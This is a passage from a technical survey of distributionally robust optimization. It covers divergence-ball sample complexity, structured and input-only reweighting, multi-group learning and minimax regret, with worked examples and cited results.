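Again only losses above η count, and the power k* gives the largest of them extra influence. With k = 2, the second term is c times the root mean square of the excess over η. As k grows, k* falls towards 1 and the formula approaches CVaR. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, the expression is convex in the parameters and η together, so a learner can minimise over both at once without representing a weighting.

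The formula also shows why V̂(f) is close to V(f). If the weights average one on the sample, V̂(f) is the same minimum with sample averages in place of expectations. Let η\* be the minimizing η for f on the population, and w\* the worst weighting there. Neither depends on the sample. Because V̂(f) is a minimum over η, it is at most the value at η\*, which is a sample average with expected value V(f). Because V̂(f) is also a maximum over weightings, it is at least the estimated risk under w\*, which is also close to V(f). (The weights w\* may not average exactly one on the sample, and correcting for that requires a third average.) So V̂(f) is accurate whenever three sample averages of fixed functions are accurate.

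A weighting that singles out sample points can still have an estimated risk far above its true risk, but this does no harm because the estimated risk also can't exceed the value at η\*.

With a cap of B, each of the three averages has variance at most B. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples, B = 10 and 95% confidence, Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over 3,000 averages give a margin of 0.16. The earlier bound for a list of 20 weightings was 0.17. The margin no longer depends on the number of weightings, but it still depends on B because only about n/B of the examples lie in the tail that determines the answer.

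### What the learner pays for instead

Divergence balls don't cap individual weights, so a few can be very large. This is manageable when k is at least 2, because a limit on the k-th moment also limits the second moment to c², which keeps the effective sample size at n/c² or above. When k is below 2, the second moment can be arbitrarily large, and the estimates get worse.

Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for a predictor with bounded losses, the error of V̂(f) is of order

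n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

up to a logarithmic factor. For k ≥ 2 this is the usual 1/√n, and halving the error takes four times as many examples. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3) and halving the error takes eight times as many, and at k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as many. A cover of the predictors extends the result to a whole class and so to the predictor that the learner picks.

They also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than the logarithmic factor. For small k, the argument uses a loss that is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. A sample of n examples has a 37% chance of containing no case with loss 1, and the learner then can't tell this loss from one that is always 0. The adversary can give the rare case a weight of about (k(k − 1)ρn)^(1/k), which raises its probability to the order of n^(1/k)/n = n^(−1/k*). With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.5, the rare case can account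 for a worst-case risk of 1.0% at k = 2 and 2.6% at k = 1.5. If weights were capped at 10, it could contribute only 0.1%.

The constants in the upper bound are large. For a single predictor with k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the guaranteed margin at 95% confidence is about 3.5, even though the risk can't exceed 1. The theorem is much more useful for understanding how the error shrinks as the sample grows than for choosing a sample size.

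These results keep the radius fixed. *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) takes k = 2, shrinks the radius as ρ/n, and targets the ordinary risk. If the losses vary enough, the worst-case value on the sample is exactly the average loss plus √(2ρ/n) times the standard deviation of the losses. Minimising this value favours predictors with steady losses, and the objective stays convex when the loss is convex, unlike a direct penalty on the standard deviation. In an example constructed to show the benefit, the method's excess risk falls as (ln n)/n, while that of ERM is at least 1/√n with probability roughly 9% or more. The paper also tests the method on predicting which of 6,590 amino acid sequences an HIV enzyme cuts. With ρ = 10,000, the error on the rarer class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, while the error on the common class rose from 3.2% to 3.3%.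 But with about 5,900 training examples, this ρ gives a radius of 1.7, far more than a small correction for sampling error.

### Under the 0–1 loss, ERM already solves the problem

Because a classifier's 0–1 loss takes only two values, the adversary's problem becomes so simple that Hu and colleagues question whether it is worth solving. They show, with a short proof, that the worst-case risk over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error.

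Take a classifier with ordinary error p and any weighting in the ball. Replace the weights on the classifier's mistakes by their average, and do the same for the weights on its correct answers. The mean weight is still one, and the reweighted error is the same. The divergence can't have increased, because averaging never raises the mean of a convex function. So the adversary needs only two weights. To raise the error to q, these are q/p on the mistakes and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere, and the worst-case error is the largest q that satisfies

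p φ(q/p) + (1 − p) φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

This condition depends on the classifier only through p. The left-hand side shrinks as p rises towards q, so a classifier that makes more mistakes has a higher worst-case error, until that error reaches 1. The same argument holds on the sample, so any classifier that minimises the average error there also minimises the worst-case error.

For k = 2, the left-hand side is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), and the worst-case error is

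p + √(2ρ p(1 − p)),

or 1 once p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ). This is the mean of the 0–1 loss plus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation. At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 5% becomes 26.8%, and an error of 50% or more becomes 100%. Solving the condition numerically for other members of the family gives these worst-case errors at the same radius:

| Ordinary error | k = 2 | k = 1.5 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 37.8% |
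| 1% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.6% |

The ball is still useful for certifying a classifier's worst-case error. An ERM classifier with 1% error has at most 10.9% error on every distribution in the k = 2 ball.

### How many examples the certificate needs

The ratio of worst-case error to ordinary error is larger when the ordinary error is smaller. At k = 2 the ratio is about 5 for an ordinary error of 5%, 11 for 1%, and 101 for 0.01%. So although ERM finds the right classifier, guaranteeing a given worst-case error can take far more data than guaranteeing the same ordinary error.

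Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, work out how much more. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner must come within ε of the best worst-case error in its class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the training distribution. For a class of VC dimension d that contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed is of order

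max{1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^k*} × (d + ln(1/δ)).

Without the assumption of a perfect classifier it is of order

max{1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^max(k*, 2)} × (d + ln(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. The constants depend on k. ERM achieves both rates, again up to logarithms, and as ρ goes to 0 both formulas return to the usual ones for learning without reweighting. Earlier bounds for these balls didn't, and several of them grew without limit as the ball shrank.

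For k = 2, an analysis by Zhou and Liu in 2023 had left wide gaps between what was sufficient and what was necessary. With a fixed radius and logarithms ignored, the results compare as follows:

| | Class contains a perfect classifier | General case |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Earlier lower bound, k = 2 | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Earlier upper bound, k = 2 | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ |
| Aigner-Horev and colleagues, k = 2 | d/ε² | d/ε² |

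So the earlier upper bound was right in the first column, and the earlier lower bound was right in the second. At ε = 0.1, this cuts the general requirement from the order of 10,000d to the order of 100d.

The first column follows from how reweighting magnifies small errors. When the class contains a perfect classifier, ERM's ordinary error is of order d/n. At ρ = 0.5, a worst-case error of 10% requires an ordinary error of about 0.85%, and a worst-case error of 1% requires about 0.01%. Reducing the worst-case error tenfold therefore takes nearly a hundred times as much data, while the same reduction in ordinary error takes ten times as much.

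In the general case, the map magnifies small errors most, but small errors are also the easiest to estimate. With 10,000 examples and an ordinary error of 1%, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points and the map multiplies small changes by 5.9, which gives 0.59 points. At an ordinary error of 10%, the standard error is 0.30 points and the multiplier is 2.3, which gives 0.70 points. At k = 2 the two effects roughly cancel, and the rate stays at 1/ε². The older bound of d/ε⁴ comes from assuming the strongest magnification at every level of error. When k is below 2, magnification outweighs the ease of estimation and the smallest errors determine the sample size, while the larger errors determine it when k is above 2.

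A proof for VC classes also had to avoid covering numbers. Duchi and Namkoong measure the distance between two losses by their largest difference over all examples. The 0–1 losses of two different yes/no rules always differ by 1 on some example, so even intervals on a line have no finite cover at small distances, as Zhou and Liu point out. Zhou and Liu's own bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random noise, but the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(2k*)). For k = 2 this rate is n^(−1/4), slower than the n^(−1/2) that Aigner-Horev and colleagues obtain by working directly with the error map.

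The problem is still open for the KL ball, where the worst-case error falls only as ρ/ln(1/p) when the ordinary error p is small. At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 0.026% guarantees a worst-case error of at most 10%, but guaranteeing 1% would take an ordinary error of about 10⁻²⁴. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect that the required sample size is no longer a power of 1/ε. The same logarithm appears in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024), which seeks low error under every distribution whose entropy is within γ of the maximum. Those distributions form a KL ball of radius γ around the uniform distribution. The paper's simplest bound on the worst-case error is (γ + ln 2)/ln(1/p), where p is the error under the uniform distribution. For p = 1% and γ = 0.5, the bound is 26%, close to the exact value of 22%.

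### Training on a substitute loss

The equivalence with ERM doesn't apply directly to training on a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes that the class contains every possible classifier and that the learner knows P exactly. For the common substitute losses, the robust problem then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. The second result allows for smaller classes and finite samples, and covers predictors with a single numerical output, as in yes/no classification. If gradient-based training on the robust objective can settle at a solution, then training by plain ERM with a steeper loss can settle there too.

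For a KL ball, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius and the data. Training with these weights amounts to ERM on the steeper loss exp(ℓ/γ). When γ = 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss, this is the exponential loss plus a constant. A mislabelled example with a score of 5 on the wrong side has a logistic loss of about 5 but an exponential loss of about 148, so a few wrong labels can dominate the fit. The steeper loss may give robustness in terms of the substitute loss, but the 0–1 error is what matters at deployment.

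Experiments by Duchi and Namkoong are more favourable. They trained linear classifiers on features of handwritten digits, with a small share of typewritten digits mixed in, using the logistic loss and a ball with k = 2. Compared with ERM, the robust classifiers' error was one to two percentage points lower on typewritten digits and 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on handwritten ones. On the digit 9 the gain reached 9 points. In a second test with 120 dog breeds, accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Robustness to shift doesn't explain that overall rise, and they suspect the method was simply acting as a regulariser.

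These gains don't contradict the theorems. A linear classifier can't fit every example, and a steeper loss makes training give more weight to the examples with large losses. This helps if those examples are typewritten digits but hurts if they are mislabeled, and the ball doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Restricting the adversary by structure

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose dividing the data into groups, allowing only weights that are constant within each group, and keeping the group proportions within a divergence ball around the original ones. The averaging argument then fails, because a group contains both mistakes and correct answers and the adversary can't weight them differently.

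For the χ²-divergence with radius r, here the full E[(w − 1)²], and as long as r is not too large, the structured worst-case risk is

ordinary risk + √r × (standard deviation of the group risks).

In the two-group example from the start, f1 has errors of 2% and 40% on the two groups, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and f2 has errors of 8% and 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Their structured worst-case errors are therefore 5.8 + 11.4√r and 8.2 + 0.6√r per cent. The error of f2 is smaller once r exceeds about 0.05, which corresponds to a share of 1/6 for group B. At r = 9 the values are 40% and 10%, so the learner chooses f2, which it does not do with the unstructured ball of the same radius.

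The method adds little computation, because the adversary now sets one weight per group. For the KL ball, that weight is proportional to the exponential of the group's average loss divided by a constant, which a binary search finds. Users have to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, finer categories within a class, or the time and place of collection. They reason that data collected together are likely to become more or less common together.

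They compared the method with ERM and with the unstructured ball on eight datasets. In eight comparisons the groups were the classes, and in four they were subcategories, which they created by merging classes and keeping the original labels as groups. All classifiers were linear, and both robust methods used a KL ball of radius 0.5. Some of the results, as percentages of wrong answers, were:

| Data and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | Ordinary error: structured | Structured worst case: ERM | Structured worst case: unstructured ball | Structured worst case: structured |
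|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter, by class | 14.3 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage, by class | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter, by subcategory | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST, by subcategory | 13.3 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

The structured method had a lower structured worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons and practically the same error in the other. The unstructured ball had a higher structured worst-case error than ERM in nine comparisons and a higher ordinary error in all 12. This fits the prediction that a steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

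The structured method's gains sometimes came with a large increase in ordinary error. On the letter data with subcategories, it lowered the worst-case error by 9 points but nearly doubled the ordinary error. The comparison also favours the method, because the evaluation used the same groups, divergence and radius as its training. The experiments therefore don't measure how well it performs when the real shift cuts across the groups the user chose.

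## Shifts in the inputs and families of subgroups

A learner without a list of groups can restrict the adversary by requiring each weight to depend only on the input x, not the label y, as in covariate shift. In principle, this stops the adversary from singling out wrong labels, but on a finite sample this protection fails unless inputs repeat or the learner restricts the weights further.

### Why one label per input is not enough

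For a fixed predictor, let m(x) be the average loss at x over the labels that x can have. Since the weight doesn't depend on the label, E[w(x)ℓ] = E[w(x)m(x)]. The derivation for capped weights then goes through with m(x) in place of the loss:

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + B E[(m(x) − η)₊] }.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, build their method on this formula. Their family consists of all subpopulations, defined by their inputs, that make up at least a share 1/B of the population. They contrast it with joint DRO, where the weight may also depend on the label and the formula uses the loss itself. The joint value is never smaller and can be much larger. For example, if label noise makes a predictor wrong 10% of the time at every input, the worst-case risk under reweighting of the inputs is still 10%, while the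 joint value with a cap of 10 is 100%.

When every input occurs only once in the sample, the learner sees a loss of 0 or 1 at each input and never sees m(x). If every function of x is allowed, the adversary can give each example its own weight. It puts the largest weight on the mistakes, and the estimated worst-case risk is about 100% however large the sample is. This is the joint value, and minimising it under the 0–1 loss leads back to ERM. The estimated maximum is therefore wrong here, whereas with divergence balls it was accurate even when the estimates for single weightings were bad.

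A better estimator wouldn't help, because populations with different worst-case risks can produce the same kind of sample. One example is the noisy population above and a second population where the predictor is always wrong on a tenth of the inputs, scattered with no pattern, and always right on the rest. If no input ever repeats, a random tenth of the losses are 1 in a sample from either population. But the worst-case risk is 10% in the noisy population and 100% in the second. The learner therefore needs either several labels per input or an assumption that links nearby inputs.

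### Repeated labels

Sometimes several labels per input are available, for instance when a few annotators rate the same sentence. The learner can then average the losses at each input and put these averages into the formula. For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, n inputs and m labels for each, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is at most

C B √((1 + ln(1/δ))/min{m, n})

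with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. More inputs can't make up for too few labels. In the 10% noise example with a cap of 10 and a very large number of inputs, the estimate is 100% with one label per input, 28% with ten and about 16% with a hundred, while the true value is 10%. Some of the inputs have an unlucky set of labels, and the adversary finds them.

For many problems this is out of reach anyway. A patient has one outcome, and nobody can rerun the illness to collect nine more.

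### A minority of 15%

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a small regression problem. The input x lies between −1 and 1 and is negative in 15% of cases. The label y is |x|, plus standard normal noise when x is positive. The learner predicts y with a line through the origin, θx, and the loss is the absolute error. A slope of 1 fits the majority, where x is positive, and a slope of −1 fits the minority.

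In their account ERM chooses a slope of 1, with an average loss of 1.0 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and the slope with the most uniform performance is near 0. Solving the problem exactly, for unlimited data and a worst-case share of 15%, gives slopes that are closer together:

| Method | Slope | Average loss on the left | Average loss on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
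| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Input-only DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

So the contrast is milder than they describe, but in the same direction. Joint DRO is slightly worse for the minority than ERM, because most of the largest losses come from noise on the right. Input-only DRO ignores the noise and puts more weight on the inputs where the line itself fits badly. Joint DRO also exaggerates the risk. For a slope of 1, the average loss on the worst 15% of inputs is 1.16, but the joint objective gives 1.90.

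### Smooth weights

When labels don't repeat, the learner can borrow information from neighbouring inputs by allowing only smooth weightings. Duchi and colleagues use a Hölder condition,

|w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ (L‖x − x′‖)^(p−1), with p above 1 and at most 2,

up to a scaling of the weights. At p = 2, it limits how fast the weight can change as the input moves. An adversary who wants to put a large weight on one mislabelled example must now also put large weights on its neighbours. If the predictor does well on those, the adversary gains little.

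In the dual of this problem, part of an example's loss can move to another example, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and only the loss that remains above η counts. An isolated large loss spreads to nearby examples, but a cluster of large losses stays in place. With L = 0, all weights are equal and the method is ERM. As L grows without limit, no loss moves and the method becomes joint DRO. The problem stays convex if the loss is convex, but it has one variable for each ordered pair of examples, so 10,000 examples need 100 million variables.

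The method also replaces the cap on the weights with a limit on one of their moments, as in a divergence ball. This enlarges the family, so the objective is an upper bound on the worst-case risk over capped weights. The limit is on the second moment when p = 2, and the bound tightens as p falls towards 1.

Suppose that m(x) is itself smooth and the data are bounded. Duchi and colleagues show that the worst-case risk of the learned predictor then exceeds the smallest possible value of this upper bound by an amount of order

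n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)),

where d, which must be above 1, is the number of input dimensions. (A tuning parameter adds a further term that doesn't shrink with n while the parameter stays fixed.) With p = 2 and d = 10, the rate is n^(−1/11), and halving the error takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data. With p = 1.5 it takes about four million times as much. The cause is that points in many dimensions are far apart. Halving the spacing between points in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many points, and the label counts as an eleventh dimension in the proof.

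A one-sided guarantee needs much less data. For a given predictor, the sample value plus a margin of order n^(−1/4) is an upper bound on the true value, whatever the dimension. Halving that margin takes 16 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect that this is why their method does better in practice than the main theorem suggests.

Another way to make weights smooth is to build them from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The weighting is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, and a limit on its norm keeps it from varying too sharply. Agarwal and Zhang mention this option because limiting the divergence of the input distribution alone gives no convenient closed form. In simulations by Duchi and colleagues with 5,000 examples and between 2 and 50 dimensions, the kernel version lost less accuracy as the dimension grew, but the Hölder versions had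 lower worst-case loss overall. With a single input variable, the kernel version's loss stayed high even with large samples. When they trained for a worst-case share of 15% and tested on the worst 5%, only the Hölder version with the moment limit gave reasonable results.

### Results with smooth weights

In further simulations based on the 15% example, Duchi and colleagues trained for the worst 30% of inputs and tested on the worst 5%. With up to 10 dimensions, the smooth method was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO from about 500 examples. With 50 dimensions, it beat both when there were more than 1,000 examples. For every test share they tried, its loss was at most 1.2 times that of a predictor trained with knowledge of the groups. The simulated shift fits the method's assumptions exactly, so real data are a harder test.

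One real dataset has repeated labels because 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words from 0 to 10. Duchi and colleagues trained on 1,989 single ratings and used the averaged ratings to measure worst-case loss. All methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of the pairs, ERM did little better than guessing. Joint DRO cut ERM's error on those pairs by nearly half, and the smooth method reduced it further.

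They then trained on 1,500 red wines and predicted the quality of white wines from chemical measurements. For smoothness settings from 0.1 to 300, the smooth method had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO, both on all white wines and on their worst-off fractions. The theory doesn't explain this gain, because no reweighting of red wines produces white ones.

The third dataset, COMPAS, records whether people with a criminal conviction reoffended. For each of seven yes/no attributes, they split the test set in two and recorded the error on the worse half. These are the results for three of the attributes, in percentage points, with changes relative to ERM:

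| Method | Young | Black | Other race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, error | 44.6 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| Joint DRO, p = 2 | +4.0 | +9.7 | +10.9 |
| Joint DRO, p = 1 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +6.6 |
| Smooth weights, L = 0.01 | +1.4 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Smooth weights, L = 0.001 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −2.6 |

With L = 0.001, the error fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six attributes and rose slightly on the seventh, which already had the highest error. The reported uncertainty is about ±1 point, so the gains over ERM are modest. The damage from joint DRO is much clearer. It fits the theory, because reoffending is hard to predict and many of the largest losses are noise.

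The approach assumes that people with the same recorded features have the same risk in every group. This may also be false for recidivism, because unrecorded factors such as income and location may affect reoffending and vary between groups. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to hidden factors that change the average loss at any x by at most a set amount. The extension is the same as the smooth method when this amount is zero, and it approaches joint DRO as the amount grows.

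### Subgroups defined by rules

People who audit a classifier often want guarantees for subgroups they can describe, such as women over 60 in a particular region. Checking each attribute separately can miss serious problems. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example with two races and two genders, where all four combinations are equally common. A classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman, but no black women or white men, still accepts half of each race and half of each gender. They call this fairness gerrymandering.

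A classifier can't protect every possible subgroup, because one of them consists of exactly the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider subgroups defined by a class of rules with finite VC dimension, such as combinations of attributes or linear thresholds on them. We can use the tools already introduced to bound how much additional data such a family requires.

Let g(x) be 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, and let P(g) be the subgroup's share of the population, its mass. The weighting g(x)/P(g) has mean one and turns the training distribution into that of the subgroup. Its largest value is 1/P(g), and so is its second moment. If every subgroup has mass at least γ, the earlier bound for finite families becomes

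√(2L/(γn)) + L/(3γn), where L = ln(2|F||G|/δ)

and G is the family of subgroups.

For an infinite G, covers at small distances fail, as they do for the 0–1 loss, so the proof counts patterns on the sample instead. Intervals on a line can pick out about 50 million different subsets of 10,000 points, which is a tiny number next to the 2^10,000 subsets that exist. In general, rules of VC dimension d produce at most (3n/d)^d patterns on n points, provided n is at least d. The next step is to imagine a second sample of the same size. If the estimate for some predictor and subgroup is far from the truth, the two samples will probably disagree about that pair. On the 2n points together there are only finitely many patterns of membership and of mistakes, so the union bound applies. The number of combined patterns is at most the product of the two counts, and its logarithm is at most

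d_G ln(6n/d_G) + d_F ln(6n/d_F),

where d_G and d_F are the VC dimensions of the subgroup rules and the predictors. The two dimensions add up because the counts multiply.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true and estimated risk is at most 9√(D/n_g) for every predictor and every subgroup, where n_g is the number of examples in the subgroup and D is twice that logarithm plus ln(8/δ). Since n_g is about P(g)n, an accuracy of ε on all subgroups of mass at least γ takes of the order of

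(d_F + d_G)/(γε²)

examples, up to logarithms. By the 2e argument, this is also enough for DRO over the family. Richer subgroup rules add to the cost, while rarer subgroups multiply it, just as with finite lists. The constants are large. With both VC dimensions equal to 3 and γ = 10%, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 only from about 17 million examples.

To avoid the factor 1/γ, Kearns and colleagues take the difference between a subgroup's acceptance rate or false positive rate and that of the whole population, and multiply it by the subgroup's mass. (For false positives, only people with a negative label count towards the mass.) A 50-point difference for 1% of the population then counts the same as a 5-point difference for 10%, so small subgroups are only weakly protected. They can estimate this product to within ε from about (d_F + d_G)/ε² examples.

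Finding the worst subgroup is a separate difficulty. Kearns and colleagues show that it is computationally equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes slightly better than chance, using rules from the given class. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, but ordinary learning methods often can on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for subgroups while training classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime. They approximately equalised false positive rates over all subgroups defined by linear thresholds on 18 protected attributes. However, a heuristic search can miss a bad subgroup, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

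### Learning one predictor for many overlapping groups

A predictor with low worst-case risk can still do much worse than necessary on one group if another group is harder to predict. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, instead ask for a predictor whose risk on every group of mass at least γ is within ε of the smallest risk that any predictor in F attains on that group. Different groups can have different best predictors in F, so the learner may have to combine several.

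When groups don't overlap, a single predictor can use each group's best predictor on that group. Overlap makes this harder, because the best predictors for two groups may differ on the people they share. For losses that average over individuals, such as the 0–1 loss, one predictor can always be best for every group, because the best prediction for each input is the same whichever group is considered. Rothblum and Yona show that this fails for some other losses. In their example, the loss combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently, and two overlapping groups need opposite labels for the same person.

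Their algorithm handles finite families of groups and predictors, and the sample size it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of each. They warn that the guarantee is only as good as the choice of groups and predictors, since someone who wants to discriminate can delete the features that would define a group.

Tosh and Hsu give a simple method that also works for infinite families. It starts with the ERM predictor and searches for a group on which some member of F beats the current predictor by more than a set threshold. It then adds a rule to the front of a list to use that member of F for everyone in the group, and repeats the search until no such group is left. Each new rule lowers the overall error on the sample by at least the threshold times the group's mass. With an initial error of 20%, a threshold of 5 points and groups of at least 10%, the list can therefore have at most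 40 rules. The method's weakness is that the sample size it needs grows as 1/(γ²ε³).

For finite families, their second method needs only about ln(|F||G|)/(γε²) examples, which is close to the number needed if the relevant group were known in advance. But it keeps a separate weight for every group-predictor pair, so it is impractical for large families.

Three papers from 2026 narrow the gap for infinite families. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each group has a perfect predictor in F. On the order of (d_F + d_G)/(γε) examples are then enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner searches among all functions that agree with some member of F on each group. This class can have infinite VC dimension, but the bound still holds because only the errors within single groups matter. The search is NP-hard, so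 it probably has no efficient algorithm.

If the learner must do well on only one group, fixed before the sample is drawn, the bound of Ardeshir and colleagues doesn't depend on G, even though the learner doesn't know which group it is. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, sharpen this comparison, again assuming a perfect predictor for each group. For a group fixed in advance, the expected error times the group's mass falls as 1/n. For the learned predictor's worst group, which can be identified only after seeing the data, it falls as (ln n)/n, slower by only a logarithmic factor, and they prove that this rate can't be improved in general.

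*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm for the case where perfect predictors may not exist. It requires each group's excess risk, multiplied by the group's mass, to be at most ε. The algorithm needs about (d_F + d_G)/ε² examples, where d_F and d_G are the VC dimensions of the predictor and group classes. Under mild conditions on the two classes, no learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm works without listing the groups, using a routine that finds the best pair of a group and a predictor for given weights on the data. Separate routines for groups and for predictors can't in general replace this joint one unless P = NP.

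Small groups are still expensive. An excess risk of ε within every group of mass γ requires an accuracy of γε in the weighted measure, so the sample size becomes (d_F + d_G)/(γ²ε²). Okoroafor reduces γ² to γ when each input belongs to at most k groups and the learner can list them. For 1% groups, this saves a factor of 100. If the groups are all combinations of values of 18 attributes, then k is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, but the sample size depends only on its logarithm, about 12. The computation does grow with k, with up to 2k/ε training runs, which is about 10 million at ε = 0.05. (*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) handles infinite families in another way, using half of the data to choose a finite set of representative groups and the other half to learn from them.)

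### What richer families cost

The table below lists the data requirements for families that depend only on the input, ignoring logarithms and constants. The first two rows are for DRO with subgroups of mass at least γ. The last two are for a fixed predictor with weights capped at 1/γ.

| Weight family | Examples for accuracy ε | Extra data to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| A list of k subgroups | (d_F + ln k)/(γε²) | 4 times |
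| Subgroups from rules of VC dimension d_G | (d_F + d_G)/(γε²) | 4 times |
| Smooth weights in d dimensions, p = 2 | 1/ε^(d+1) | 2^(d+1) times |
| All functions of x, repeated labels | 1/(γε)² inputs, with as many labels for each | 16 times |
| All functions of x, one label each | No number is enough | – |

The family of all capped weightings of inputs and labels together is larger than any family of capped weights on inputs alone, yet its worst-case risk can be estimated for a fixed predictor from only about 1/(γε²) examples. This is because its dual uses losses that the learner observes, while the input-only dual needs the average loss at each input, which the learner doesn't observe. A learner can therefore always use the joint worst-case risk as an upper bound on the risk under capped input-only weights. With noisy labels that bound may be nearly useless, as in the example where it was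 100% and the true worst-case risk was 10%.

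## Worst-case risk or worst-case regret

A predictor's risk under a distribution includes error that a better predictor could avoid and noise that no predictor could remove. Worst-case risk counts both, so if one distribution in the family is much noisier than the others, the learner fits that one and largely ignores the rest. Agarwal and Zhang propose subtracting the smallest risk that any predictor in the class F attains. The regret of f under a weighting w is

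Regret_w(f) = R_w(f) − min over g in F of R_w(g),

and minimax regret optimisation chooses the predictor whose largest regret over W is smallest.

### When noise decides the worst case

In Agarwal and Zhang's example, the learner estimates a number under squared loss and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. Under the second distribution, an estimate f has risk 0.25 + (f − 0.5)², where 0.25 is the variance of the outcome.

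| Estimate | Risk, fixed outcome | Risk, coin | Worst-case risk | Regret, fixed outcome | Regret, coin | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which saves 0.03 on the coin and costs 0.21 on the fixed outcome. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

The same effect appears if the learner may choose any number. DRO then picks 0.5, the mean of the coin, and minimax regret picks 0.3, halfway between the two means. Suppose the second distribution keeps its mean of 0.5 but has a smaller variance v. DRO's estimate is then 0.3 + 1.25v for v up to 0.16 and 0.5 for larger v. The minimax regret estimate is 0.3 for every v.

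Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, give the general condition for linear regression. Group DRO returns exactly the best coefficients for one group if that group's noise is at least as large as the risk of those coefficients on every other group. The example meets this condition, with noise of 0.25 and a risk of 0.16 on the other group. Minimax regret never returns one group's best coefficients unless all groups share them.

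*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) points out that under squared loss, the risk is the mean squared distance between the prediction and the true average label at each input, plus the label noise. The noise is the same for every predictor, so it cancels in the regret. If the class contains the true average for each distribution, only the distance remains. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) notes that minimax regret then gives the same solution as DRO would without noise.

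One older method subtracts a simpler baseline, the risk of always predicting zero. This also removes the noise, but it doesn't work as well. In the example with free choice of estimate, the method picks 0.1 because it favours whichever mean is closest to zero. Mo and colleagues show that it predicts zero for everyone if even one group has all its coefficients at zero.

"Regret" also has a second meaning in this literature. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) compares a decision with the best one given perfect knowledge of the outcome. Regret against that benchmark would still include the coin's noise, since someone who knows how the coin lands has a loss of zero.

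### A case where DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that counts against their own method, with three predictors, a, b and c, and two distributions. The risk of c on the first distribution is 0.5 plus a small amount, here 0.01.

| Predictor | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
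| b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
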